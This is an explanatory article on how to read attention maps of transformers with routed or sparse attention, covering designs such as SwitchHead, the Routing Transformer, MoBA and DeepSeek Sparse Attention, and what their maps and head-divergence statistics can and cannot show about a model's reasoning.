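# Attention maps of models with routed attention, and what they show about the models' reasoning

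## How routed attention works and what its maps show

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use attention to move information between positions in a text. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each position, every head computes attention weights, which are shares between 0 and 1 that determine how much each source position counts in the head's average. An attention map plots one head's weights, with receiving positions as rows and source positions as columns. Darker cells usually represent larger weights.

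In a standard transformer, every head runs on every token (a word or a piece of a word) and compares it with all the tokens before it. Models with routed attention skip part of this work by using a small component, the router, to score the available heads, projections or tokens for each input and select a few. The main aim is to reduce computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Designers have also presented routing as a way to help people understand the model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture of Attention Heads*, describe their routing as "a new perspective to discuss the model's interpretability", and Csordás, Piękos and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchHead*, describe their router's selections as often interpretable and print attention maps beside them. The conclusions such maps can support depend first on what the architecture puts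 into them.

### A standard attention head

The model begins by turning each token into a vector $x_t$, a list of numbers. A head holds three learned matrices and multiplies $x_t$ by each of them, which gives a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The head then compares each token's query with the keys, turns the results into a probability distribution and takes a weighted average of the value vectors, as Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, set out in their survey. Language models add a causal mask, which removes all later tokens from the comparison. For receiving position $t$ and source position $s$ the arithmetic is

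$$a_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}\,v_s ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function. Its exponentials make every score positive, and its denominator makes each row of weights add up to 1. An attention weight is therefore a relative quantity: add a token to the sum in the denominator, or take one away, and every weight in the row changes.

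An output projection, the matrix $W_O$, then writes $o_t$ back into the model's running representation of the text, and the results of all heads add up. Csordás and colleagues write the whole layer as

$$y=\sum_h A^hV^hW_O^h ,$$

with $A^h$ for the attention weights of head $h$, $V^h$ for its value vectors and $W_O^h$ for its part of the output projection. Each term belongs to one head, so a router can drop or rescale a head without touching the arithmetic of the others. An attention map plots $A^h$. The other two factors do not appear on it.

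### Routing to whole heads

Mixture of Attention Heads, or MoA, replaces the fixed set of heads with a pool of attention experts, interchangeable heads among which a router selects $k$ for each token. The router is a single matrix $W_g$. It produces a probability $p_{i,t}$ for every expert $i$, keeps the set $G_t$ of the $k$ most probable ones and rescales their probabilities:

$$p_{i,t}=\mathrm{softmax}_i(x_tW_g),\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}}{\sum_{j\in G_t}p_{j,t}},\qquad y_t=\sum_{i\in G_t}w_{i,t}\,E_i(x_t).$$

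$E_i(x_t)$ is the output of expert $i$ for token $t$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the gate, the number by which the router scales that output. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues let all experts share one set of keys and values. The experts differ only in their query and output projections, so their maps show different weightings of the same value vectors.

An expert's map has no row for a token that the router did not assign to that expert, but it still has a column for every token. The number of missing rows depends on the configuration. The larger translation model in the paper uses 16 of its 32 experts for each token. The smaller one uses all eight of its experts, so no rows are missing and the router only weights the heads' outputs.

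In *MoH*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep some heads always active and route among the rest. They also converted LLaMA3-8B to this design by training it further on about 400 billion tokens. The converted model uses 75 per cent of its heads for each token and averaged 64.0 per cent accuracy across 14 benchmarks, somewhat higher than the original.

### Routing to projections inside a head

In developing SwitchHead, Csordás and colleagues also began by letting each receiving token choose whole heads. This worked but saved little computation, so they moved away from it. Each entry of an attention matrix depends on a pair of tokens, but the choice of heads depended only on the receiving token. If different receiving tokens choose different heads, the model may still have to compute keys and value vectors for all heads.

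Their solution keeps a small number of heads, each with a complete attention matrix, and gives every head several interchangeable value and output projections. One router works on the source side and another on the destination side:

$$V^h=\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_S^h}s_S^h[e]\,xW_V^{h,e},\qquad y=\sum_h\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_D^h}s_D^h[e]\,A^hV^hW_O^{h,e}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_S^h$ and $\mathcal E_D^h$ are the sets of selected projections, and $s_S^h$ and $s_D^h$ are the gates. A sigmoid function maps each score to a gate between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the gates need not add up to 1, unlike MoA's.

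The choice of which projections to route was an experimental result. The team tried every combination of routed and fixed projections. Routing the output projection turned out to be necessary to match an unrouted model, routing keys and queries brought nothing, and the best version routed values and outputs. With 47 million parameters and two heads, it reached a perplexity of 12.27 on the Wikitext-103 corpus, against 12.31 for a standard model with ten heads, at about 38 per cent of the multiplications. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

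A SwitchHead attention map looks just like an ordinary one, with a complete lower triangle. It does not directly show the router's decisions, because they act on the value vectors before the weighted average and on the result after it. Two cells in one row can have equal weights even though their value vectors come from different projections with different gates.

### Routing to source tokens

The remaining family of designs leaves the heads in place and restricts which source tokens a query can use. In the notation of Roy, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers*, each receiving position $t$ has a set $S_t$ of permitted sources, and the head averages over those alone:

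$$o_t=\sum_{s\in S_t}a_{t,s}\,v_s .$$

The Routing Transformer builds $S_t$ by clustering. It learns a set of centroids, which are reference points in the space of queries and keys, and each query can use only the keys that belong to the same centroid. The model scales queries and keys to unit length, so $\lVert q-k\rVert^2=2-2\,q\cdot k$, and a query scores higher with keys that are closer to it. If a query and a key both lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one centroid, they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so $q\cdot k>1-2\varepsilon^2$. Roy and colleagues conclude from this that their clustering preserves large attention weights.

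The inequality implies only that tokens in the same tight cluster score highly with each other. A query and a key can also lie close together on opposite sides of the border between two clusters, and then the router drops a pair that full attention would have weighted heavily. The practical version can also leave a token out of every cluster by accident. To keep clusters equal in size, each centroid takes a fixed number of its nearest tokens. The total number of places equals the number of tokens, so if one token fills two places, another gets none.

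On average, though, the learned clusters find useful sources. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images that the models generated pixel by pixel, random selection of sources gave a prediction error of 3.076 bits per dimension, compared with 2.971 for learned clusters in the same configuration and 3.009 for a model that used only nearby pixels. The clusters can still exclude useful sources in any single row. In most of these models, half the heads used a window of recent positions instead of routing, so a map's meaning also depends on which kind of head produced it.

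Four later designs select tokens differently:

- In Mixture of Sparse Attention, by Piękos, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Mixture of Sparse Attention*, each head scores all tokens, keeps its own best $k$ and computes attention only among them. A token outside that selection gets an output of zero from the head, so the map has blank rows as well as blank columns.
- MoBA, which Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoBA*, developed at the company Moonshot AI, cuts the text into blocks and compares each query with the average key of every earlier block. The query then uses the few best blocks, and always its own.
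- Native Sparse Attention, from Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, adds up three gated branches: compressed summaries of all blocks, the individual tokens of selected blocks, and a window of recent tokens. A token outside the selected blocks can still reach the output through its block's summary.
- DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), scores every earlier token with a small separate network, the indexer, and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the attention heads.

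MoBA can miss a relevant token because it scores each block by the query's product with the block's average key, which equals the average of the query's products with the individual keys. If one key in a block of 512 tokens scores 10 and the others score 0, the block scores about 0.02 and loses to a block in which every key scores 0.1. In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to find that MoBA's performance depends critically on how well the router separates relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. They recommend smaller blocks.

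In DeepSeek Sparse Attention the score behind the selection is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w^I_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and $j$ runs over the indexer's own heads. The indexer's queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out, and according to *HISA* (2026) the selected set is all that passes from one to the other. A token can rank first with the indexer and then receive a tiny attention weight.

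DeepSeek-AI trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. For 1,000 steps, while the model still uses full attention, the indexer learns to reproduce the attention weights summed over all heads. For another 15,000 steps, the model selects 2,048 tokens per query, and the indexer is trained to match the main attention on only those tokens. Two weaknesses follow from this method. A token that matters to a single head counts for little in a sum over many heads. And once selection has begun, the indexer gets no direct correction for wrongly excluding a token, because training compares only the selected tokens. These weaknesses seem to do little harm on average, since *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss on short or long texts compared with the company's preceding model, which used full attention.

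### Token selection in current large models

Large deployed models use the variety that routes to source tokens. The successor series, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind merges neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and then uses an indexer to select among them. The other compresses much more strongly and attends to all the resulting entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 41 layers of V4-Flash, the smaller model of the series, reach across the whole text. Of these, 21 select their top 512 entries, and the other 20 attend to a version compressed 128 to 1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report, describes a 40-layer model that uses a newer version of compressed sparse attention in all layers after the first two. Lu and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that Moonshot AI was already using MoBA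 to serve long-context requests to its assistant, Kimi.

*StreamIndex* (2026) gives the V4 settings as one compressed entry for every four tokens, 512 or 1,024 selected entries per query, and texts of up to a million tokens. A million tokens make 250,000 entries, so selecting 512 would leave the last row of the attention map about 99.8 per cent blank. Each column would stand for a group of tokens.

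The evidence on the other two kinds of routing comes from smaller models. The routed LLaMA3-8B has eight billion parameters, and the largest model in the main SwitchHead experiments has 262 million.

### Selection, weight and contribution

It is easy to run together three quantities when looking at a plot from a routed model. The router's selection settles whether a head, projection or token takes part at all. The attention weight is a token's share among those taking part. The contribution is the vector that reaches the running representation, and for a head $h$ with gate $g_{t,h}$ it is

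$$c_{t,s}=g_{t,h}\;a_{t,s}\;v_sW_O^h .$$

In MoA the gate is the rescaled router probability, and in Mixture of Sparse Attention it is the token's router score. SwitchHead applies gates both inside the value vector and at the output. MoBA's gate is either 0 or 1 and rescales nothing, so for MoBA we only need to distinguish selection from attention weight before considering the value vectors.

A small example shows the difference between selection and weight. Suppose the router selects three tokens for a query, with scores (after division by $\sqrt d$) of 2, 1 and 0, and excludes a fourth that would have scored 3. The exponentials of the three selected scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11.

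| Token | Score | Weight with routing | Weight under full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fourth (excluded) | 3 | none | 0.64 |

The first token dominates its row of the map with a weight of 0.67, but under full attention it would have come a distant second. Routing preserves the ratios among the three admitted tokens (the first still gets 2.7 times the weight of the second) and multiplies all three weights by 2.8. The 0.67 therefore shows that this token outweighed the other two the router admitted, but it can't be used to compare the token with the rest of the text.

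The fourth token's cell is blank because the router excluded the token, so the head never scored it. If the router also admits a fifth token with a score of −4, that token's weight is below 0.002, and its cell looks blank too on any ordinary colour scale. In an unrouted model, a blank cell always means a very small weight, except in the triangle of later tokens that the causal mask removes, whose position is known. In some routed designs, a token that the head itself never scored was still used in routing. DeepSeek's indexer scores the excluded token, and MoBA averages its key into a block.

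Someone with access to the model can separate the two cases by plotting the router's selection in a different colour. In MoBA or DeepSeek Sparse Attention, they can also compute the missing score afterwards and get a figure like the 0.64 in the table. That figure is hypothetical, because the later layers received nothing from the excluded token through this head. If the model was trained with selection switched on, training also did little to shape the head's scores for tokens it does not use.

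Gating can make a token with a lower attention weight contribute more than one with a higher weight. Suppose the first token's weight of 0.67 belongs to a head with a gate of 0.1, while another head with a gate of 0.9 gives some token a weight of 0.09. The products are 0.067 and 0.081, so if the projected value vectors are equally long, the fainter cell on the map contributes more than the darker one. Small gate values also occur in practice, including outside routed models. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) summarises experiments by Qiu and colleagues with sigmoid gates after the value or output projection, a mechanism since built into the model Qwen3-Next. The average gate value was about 0.12. The gates also changed the maps, reducing the share of attention going to the first token of the text from 47 per cent to under 5.

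### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it reflects what actually produced that output. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

If the query in the example belongs to the word "it", the first token is "cup" and the excluded fourth token is "shelf", a reader of the map will probably conclude that the model took "it" to mean the cup. This interpretation is plausible, since a person might well read the sentence the same way, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. The head's gate may be close to zero, another head may have carried the information that settled the answer, or "shelf" may have been excluded only because the rest of its block was irrelevant. Conversely, the answer may depend on a head whose map shows scattered weights that nobody can interpret.

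Attention weights are the exact numbers the head used to average its value vectors, so the weights themselves are not in dispute. The dispute over attention maps is about inferring from those weights why the model produced its answer. In a routed model, that inference must also account for the router's selection and its gates.

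## Reading attention maps by eye

Attention maps became popular as explanations partly because they resemble human reading. A person who reads "her" thinks back to the woman it refers to, and a map can similarly have a dark cell in the row for "her" and the column for "lawyer". Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the early interest to this resemblance. The internal states of recurrent networks, the older kind of language model, offered nothing similar to look at.

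Much of the early excitement concerned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found heads that linked verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners and pronouns to the people they referred to, with what they called "remarkably high accuracy". As well as looking at plots, they compared the heads' links with correct answers. They also built a small classifier that took the attention weights as input and used it to show that the weights contain a good deal of information about grammar. This does not show whether BERT uses that information to produce its outputs.

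Many of BERT's heads had no counterpart in human reading. Some attended to the markers that separate sentences, some to the token a fixed number of positions away, and some spread their attention over the whole sentence.

Researchers no longer hold that such maps explain a model's decisions. Kadem and Zheng describe that belief as the first phase of a long debate, when researchers assumed, usually without saying so, that heavily attended tokens were important to the output. They still recommend using plots to generate hypotheses that experiments can test. The practice also continues in teaching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), for example, has a section headed "Visualizing Attention for Explainability".

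BERT runs every head on every token. In a routed model, readers can inspect the router's selections as well as the attention maps, and SwitchHead examines both.

### SwitchHead's maps and experts

To save computation, Csordás and colleagues designed SwitchHead, which routes among value and output projections inside each head. Their paper ends with a short analysis of the model's attention maps. They began with ListOps, a set of nested list operations, because small algorithmic tasks tend to be easier to interpret than language. For example, [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]] asks for the median of 4, 8, 5 and the largest of 8, 4 and 9. The inner operation gives 9, so the median is 6.5, which the task rounds down to 6. The other operations are the minimum and the last digit of the sum.

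The team trained a standard transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer, and a SwitchHead model with two heads and the same number of parameters. Both reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new expressions like those in the training data. A standard model with two heads stopped improving at around 80 per cent. ListOps requires only a single answer, so these models have no causal mask. Every token can attend to tokens on both sides, so the maps fill the whole square.

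The team then drew one map per layer, in which each cell holds the largest weight any head gives to that pair of tokens. They call the maps of the standard model and SwitchHead "qualitatively similar", and add that different starting values and learning dynamics would rule out a perfect overlap.

They also plotted individual SwitchHead heads, with the selected output experts along the left edge of each map and the selected value experts along the bottom. The output experts specialised by operation, while the value experts distinguished numbers from closing parentheses. The attention weights appeared to spread information about unbroken runs of numbers.

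How much the expert selections reveal depends on where they occur. SwitchHead's router multiplies a token's current representation by a matrix, so it can separate digits from parentheses by token type alone. Token type could also explain the output experts' specialisation if it appears at the operator itself, where the token is MAX or MED. If the router also selects the MAX expert for digits inside a MAX list, it must be using information that earlier layers brought to those digits, which would be more interesting. Counting selections over many expressions could settle this.

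The accuracy figures also indicate how much of the model the maps leave out. SwitchHead and the standard two-head model both compute two attention matrices per layer, but their accuracies differ by about 15 percentage points. Training may have given them different attention weights, but the designed difference is SwitchHead's routed projections, which the maps don't show.

The team found attention in language models harder to interpret. They compared a 47-million-parameter SwitchHead model with a standard model of the same size, and again judged the maps qualitatively similar. Both models contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The printed example shows each model copying "Homarus", a good choice because a model is unlikely to predict such a rare name from general patterns in English.

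Both models also had maps with vertical stripes. A stripe means that many receiving positions attend to the same source. It looks the same whether that source holds information they all use or is an attention sink, a position that draws much attention while carrying little information.

These claims are modest. Csordás and colleagues write that it is "often possible" to interpret the selections, and they never use a map in their analysis to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In the introduction, they go further and take the similarity of the maps as a sign of "a significant reduction in redundancy without a loss of expressivity". The accuracy and perplexity results support the claim that expressivity is not lost, while the claim that redundancy is reduced rests on the merged maps.

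### Maps of a known calculation

Three of SwitchHead's four designers, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, had already used attention maps to study algorithmic tasks in *The Neural Data Router* (2021). They wanted a transformer that could solve longer problems than it had seen in training. "Routing" here means moving each intermediate result to the position that needs it. The model does not select heads or tokens, and all its heads run at every position. The work is therefore evidence about how to read maps, but it does not show that selective routing makes them more readable.

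The design differs from a standard transformer in two main ways. A copy gate lets a position keep its current state unchanged:

$$h^{(i,t+1)}=g^{(i,t+1)}\odot u^{(i,t+1)}+\bigl(1-g^{(i,t+1)}\bigr)\odot h^{(i,t)} .$$

Here $h^{(i,t)}$ is the state of position $i$ at step $t$, $u$ is the proposed new state, $g$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. When $g$ is 0, the state does not change.

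The other change, geometric attention, favours the closest match. The model computes a probability $P_{i,j}$ that source $j$ matches what position $i$ needs, and multiplies it by the probability that no closer source matches:

$$A_{i,j}=P_{i,j}\prod_{k\in S_{i,j}}(1-P_{i,k}),$$

where $S_{i,j}$ contains the sources closer to $i$ than $j$ is. If two sources both match with a probability of 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The weights in a row need not add up to 1, so a position that finds no match has an almost blank row.

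All layers use the same parameters, so each layer repeats the same step. Head 13 at step 6 is therefore the same head as at step 0, and a reader can follow it through the calculation. In an ordinary transformer, heads with the same number in different layers are unrelated.

The simpler of the two plotted tasks is to look up symbols in tables. In the input "b a d 101", the model must apply function d to the symbol 101, then function a to the result, and then function b. The training examples used up to five functions and the test examples nine or ten. The Neural Data Router had only one head for this task, so its map shows all the attention in a step.

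In the plots, each position attends to its neighbour on the right, and the gates open one after another as the inputs become available. The final position, from which the researchers take the model's answer, instead attends to the position of the last function to be applied, and its attention becomes sharp only when the result is ready. In an example with ten functions, the last sharp read occurs at step 10.

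The model answered all the longer test problems correctly. On the backward version, a transformer with a standard encoding of relative positions got 13 per cent right, about what it would get by guessing among eight symbols, and its maps quickly became blurry. The difference in sharpness is harder to interpret than the difference in accuracy, because the weaker model had four heads. If the plot merges them, that alone would make it look blurrier.

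The researchers followed a harder calculation in ListOps. Their main example nests five operations. The innermost, MAX, takes the numbers 2, 4, 0, 8 and 9, and MIN takes 1, 7, 4 and the result of MAX. The first MED takes the result of MIN and a 7, while the second takes 8, 5 and 8. The outer sum adds the results of both MEDs to 5, 0 and 7. The model for this task had 16 heads. The table shows their reading of the maps alongside the calculation.

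| Step | Their reading of the maps | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In head 13, the numbers in MAX and the second MED attend to their operators, and so do the 1, 7 and 4 in MIN | MAX and the second MED have all their arguments, while MIN lacks one |
| 1 | Head 5 copies 9 to the position of MAX | The maximum is 9 |
| 2 | Head 7 copies 8 to the position of the second MED | The median of 8, 5 and 8 is 8 |
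| 3 | A link between MAX and MIN appears in head 13 | The result of MAX completes the arguments of MIN |
| 6 | Head 3 copies 1 to the position of MIN, and head 13 links all the arguments of the first MED | The minimum of 1, 7, 4 and 9 is 1 |
| 7 | Heads 3 and 5 bring 1 and 7 to the position of the first MED | The median of 1 and 7 is 4 |

The gates open in the same order, first for the most deeply nested operations and then for the operations that contain them. After about eight or nine steps the attention hardly changes, which fits an expression nested only four deep.

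Such a reading can be checked when the calculation is known, because it is then clear in advance which results depend on which. MIN depends on the result of MAX. If head 13 had linked MAX to MIN at step 0, or if the gate at the outer sum had opened before the inner gates, that would have been evidence against the proposed interpretation. Readers of a language model's map have no agreed list of steps to compare it with, so almost any link between related words can seem reasonable.

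Inspecting attention maps also helped the researchers find a fault. An intermediate version of the model, with the copy gate but without geometric attention, solved 99 per cent of the longer lookup problems when the functions appeared in their order of use, but only 19 per cent when the order was reversed. The researchers concluded from the maps that the model was finding the last function by its distance from the final position, which grows with input length in the reversed order. They added a mechanism that let the model also use absolute positions, and accuracy on the reversed problems rose to 98 per cent. The success of this fix is much better evidence for their interpretation than the maps' appearance alone.

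An experiment on depth also supports the step-by-step reading. If the model applies about one function per layer, it should fail with too few layers for the problem. Csordás and colleagues trained versions of different depths on the lookup task. With 12 layers, the model solved at least 99 per cent of the longer problems in either order. With ten layers it solved 75 per cent in the forward order and 62 per cent in reverse, and with eight it solved fewer than 25 per cent in both. The results show how much depth the architecture needs, but they do not confirm that any particular head plays the role its map suggests.

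Even in this favourable case, the maps leave out part of the calculation. At step 7, heads bring 1 and 7 together, but the median is 4. Some other part of the model must turn the two inputs into 4, and no cell of an attention map shows this. There is a similar gap when the model copies 9 to MAX. The researchers point out that 9 is always the answer when it appears in a MAX list, so the model can copy it without comparing the five numbers.

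In the Neural Data Router paper, the researchers concentrated on the heads that seemed to take part in the main calculation, and they report that some others did not seem to play a key role. They also found some of the same patterns in a standard transformer with relative positions, at least in a few examples. That model solved 79 per cent of the deeper test expressions, compared with 99 per cent for the Neural Data Router. Readable patterns therefore do not guarantee that a model has learned the full procedure, and the researchers' description of them as "plausible control flows" is fair.

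### A map as inspiration for a router

Yuan and colleagues used an attention map to look for ideas when they designed Native Sparse Attention. They plotted attention in their 27-billion-parameter model with full attention. Large weights tended to cluster in blocks, and neighbouring keys often had similar scores. They write that this observation inspired them to select continuous blocks of source tokens instead of scattered tokens.

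Blocks would have been attractive even without the map, because graphics processors read continuous stretches of memory much faster than scattered entries. Earlier work had also reported the same continuity in attention scores. The team suggest that adjacent tokens may share some relationship in meaning with the query, but say that its exact nature needs further investigation.

The map also didn't show how a router should choose its blocks. On a three-billion-parameter model, the team tried two other ways to select blocks. One trained extra queries and keys to predict each block's average attention, while the other ranked blocks by a fixed formula. Both had a higher training loss than Native Sparse Attention. The final design averaged 0.469 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, compared with 0.437 for full attention. These results justify the design but don't prove that the original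 interpretation of the map was correct, since block selection may work well because the model adapts to it during training.

The plotted model had no router, so its map does not describe how the finished system behaves. A map of the finished system's token-selection branch would show blocks regardless of what the model had learned, because the router admits 16 blocks of 64 tokens for each query, always including the first block and two nearby ones. Heads also work in groups of 16 that share one selection, so all 16 maps in a group have the same blank regions. The sharp block edges and this agreement among heads result from the system's configuration and are not discoveries about language.

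### Merging several heads into one map

The maximum over heads appears in both the SwitchHead and the Neural Data Router papers. It reduces many maps to one, but it changes what a cell means. Suppose two heads attend to the same two source tokens:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The merged row has two dark cells. It no longer shows which head attended to which source, because swapping the heads would leave it unchanged. If the heads exchange roles from one row to the next, the merged map looks exactly like that of a model whose heads keep the same roles throughout. Adding a third head with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would not change the merged row either.

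The merged row is also no longer a distribution. A total of 1.8 cannot be a division of one head's attention, and no single head could give 0.9 to both sources. For $H$ heads, the total of a merged row can lie anywhere in the range

$$1\le\sum_s\max_h a^h_{t,s}\le H .$$

This affects the SwitchHead comparison, because the standard ListOps model's maps merge eight heads per layer and SwitchHead's merge two. A row can therefore total up to 8 in the standard model's map but only up to 2 in SwitchHead's.

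In a routed model, the merged map also leaves out the gate values, so head B's 0.9 would appear at full strength even if the router had almost switched off that head's output.

The maximum does have advantages. A cell that is nearly blank in the merged map is nearly blank in every head, which rules out a strong connection within that layer. An average would keep each row's total at 1, but a weight of 0.9 in one head out of eight would shrink to about 0.11 if the other seven ignored that source. The maximum also lets readers compare models with different numbers of heads without matching individual heads between them.

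Readers can't conclude from the merged row in the table that the standard model's extra heads were redundant. Eight heads repeating the same two patterns would produce that row, but so would heads A and B plus six heads with weaker patterns, which taking the maximum hides. Even heads with the same attention weights could do different work, since each may send different value vectors from the same source.

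### Selected examples and unmeasured similarity

Printing an attention map requires choosing a text, a layer, and either a head or a way of merging heads. For one passage, the 47-million-parameter SwitchHead model in the language comparison produces 32 maps, and its standard counterpart produces 160. The full-attention model behind Native Sparse Attention has 30 layers with 64 heads each, so it produces 1,920. With so many maps to search, finding a striking pattern is not very surprising.

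How much this matters depends on the claim. The "Homarus" maps show that each model had a head with a copying pattern on that passage, but not how often the head behaves this way or whether the model would have failed to copy the name without it. Block selection makes sense only if the block pattern that inspired Native Sparse Attention is common, so one map is weak support. Maps of heads chosen at random, or by a rule fixed before anyone looked at the plots, would be more convincing.

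Colour can also be misleading, because the plots of individual SwitchHead heads use a fixed scale from 0 to 1 for expert selections but an adaptive scale for attention weights. The same shade in two attention maps can stand for different weights, and small differences in a diffuse head can look as pronounced as large ones in a focused head.

No measure of similarity supports the judgement that two sets of maps are "qualitatively similar". One could count how many of the largest cells the maps have in common, or correlate their weights. The result would need to be compared with the similarity between two standard eight-head models trained from different starting values, which would show how much variation to expect without any change in design. The standard two-head model, which reached only about 80 per cent, would also be a useful comparison, but the paper has no maps of it. If its merged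 maps were just as similar to those of the eight-head model, the similarity would have little to do with solving the task.

Csordás and colleagues support their claim that SwitchHead is efficient with measurements of perplexity, speed and memory, which do not depend on how anyone interprets the attention maps. They print the merged ListOps maps for all layers of both models, so readers can look beyond the most attractive example, and their public code lets others draw more. They also acknowledge that the language models' maps are difficult to interpret.

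That answer covers the analysis as written, but not the sentence about redundancy in the introduction. Addressing that sentence requires comparing the standard model's individual heads, including their value vectors.

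## Statistics of attention and routing over whole datasets

A statistic over a whole dataset leaves much less room for selective examples than a few printed attention maps do. It can show how often a pattern occurs, how much it varies, and how it compares with a baseline such as a router that selects at random. The baseline matters because random selection can produce figures that look like specialisation. However, an average over thousands of positions no longer shows which word attended to which.

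### Measuring the distance between two heads

In the Routing Transformer, half the heads use a window of recent tokens and the other half let each query use only the keys in its own cluster. Roy and colleagues wanted to know how differently these local heads and routing heads distribute their attention, and they measured it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Take two heads at the same receiving position, with attention weights $P$ and $Q$ over the source tokens, and let $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$ be their average. Then

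$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_s P_s\ln\frac{P_s}{M_s}+\tfrac12\sum_s Q_s\ln\frac{Q_s}{M_s},$$

where terms with a weight of zero count as zero.

If a coin toss picks one of the two heads and a source token is then drawn according to that head's weights, the divergence is the amount of information the token gives about which head was picked. It is 0 when the heads have identical weights and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.6931, when they have no source token in common, because the token then identifies the head. Two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two tokens, but in opposite order, have a divergence of 0.37.

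The team applied this to a ten-layer model with 16 heads per layer, trained on Wikitext-103. Its router forms 16 clusters of 256 tokens each. They picked heads at random from each layer, computed the divergence over sequences of 4,096 tokens, and averaged over 10 runs:

| Layer | Two local heads | A local and a routing head | Two routing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.471 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.667 | 0.582 |
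| 2 | 0.216 | 0.590 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.605 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.627 | 0.419 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.646 | 0.469 |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.647 | 0.518 |
| 7 | 0.157 | 0.580 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.164 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| 9 | 0.210 | 0.613 | 0.358 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that routing attention is "highly non-local in nature" and that different heads specialise in very different parts of the input.

### What random selection would give

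Suppose two heads each spread their attention evenly over $n$ tokens, and a fraction $f$ of those tokens is common to both. On a common token both weights are $1/n$, so $M$ is also $1/n$ and the logarithm is zero. On a token that only one head uses, $M$ is half that head's weight and the logarithm is ln 2. Each head has a share $1-f$ of its attention on such tokens, which gives

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12(1-f)\ln 2+\tfrac12(1-f)\ln 2=(1-f)\ln 2 .$$

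If a router picked 256 of the 4,096 tokens at random, on average about 6 per cent of them would fall inside a given local window of 256 tokens. The expected divergence would be 0.94 × 0.693, or about 0.65. A head that selects at random would therefore also look highly non-local. In the comparison of local with routing heads, only layer 1 of the trained model exceeds this level.

That baseline applies to the end of the text. Near the beginning, the causal mask leaves few sources, and random selection gives about 0.57. The average baseline over all positions is about 0.63, which layers 5 and 6 also slightly exceed. Most layers still fall below it, so their routing heads are more similar to the local heads than random selections would be.

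The figures for two routing heads fit the team's conclusion less well. Two independent random selections would again give a divergence of about 0.65, but all ten layers are below that, most of them far below. Although real attention weights are uneven, the divergence still implies that, averaged over the two heads, at least a share $1-\mathrm{JSD}/\ln 2$ of the attention must go to tokens that both heads can use. This minimum is 77 per cent in layer 0, 16 per cent in layer 1, and about 40 per cent on average over the ten layers. Routing heads do differ, but they overlap much more than they would if each chose its tokens independently at random.

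The divergence between local heads is low partly because they share the same window, so they can differ only in how they weight the tokens inside it. Routing heads can also differ in which tokens they select.

Even a high divergence would not establish specialisation, which requires a head to select the same kind of token repeatedly. A head that always selects names and a head that selects a new random set of tokens for every text can differ from their neighbours by the same amount. Roy and colleagues hypothesise that routing could help keep names, dates and places consistent through a long text, because similar entities tend to have similar vectors. One could test this by counting which words share a cluster across many articles.

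### Replacing learned selection with random selection

A better test of whether the selections matter is to train a model without them and measure its performance. The Routing Transformer paper includes one such control in its CIFAR-10 comparison. The routed model has 12 layers with eight heads each. In the top eight layers, four heads per layer route, and each query can use 512 of the 3,072 positions. All the other heads are local. The control has the same configuration, but its routing heads use randomly chosen sources.

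Replacing learned selection with random selection raised the error from 2.971 to 3.076 bits per dimension, which was worse than having no long-range heads. Full attention had an error of 2.983. Roy and colleagues caution that their best models' advantage over full attention could be noise. The largest advantage is 0.033 bits, about a third of the gap between learned and random selection.

By the formula above, a random choice of 512 positions out of 3,072 has a divergence of roughly 0.58 from a local window of the same size. The random heads would therefore have looked strongly non-local in a table of divergences, even though they made the model worse. The control supports learned selection, at least in images, but it does not show that the heads specialize. Four routing heads that all made the same useful selection could also beat four random ones.

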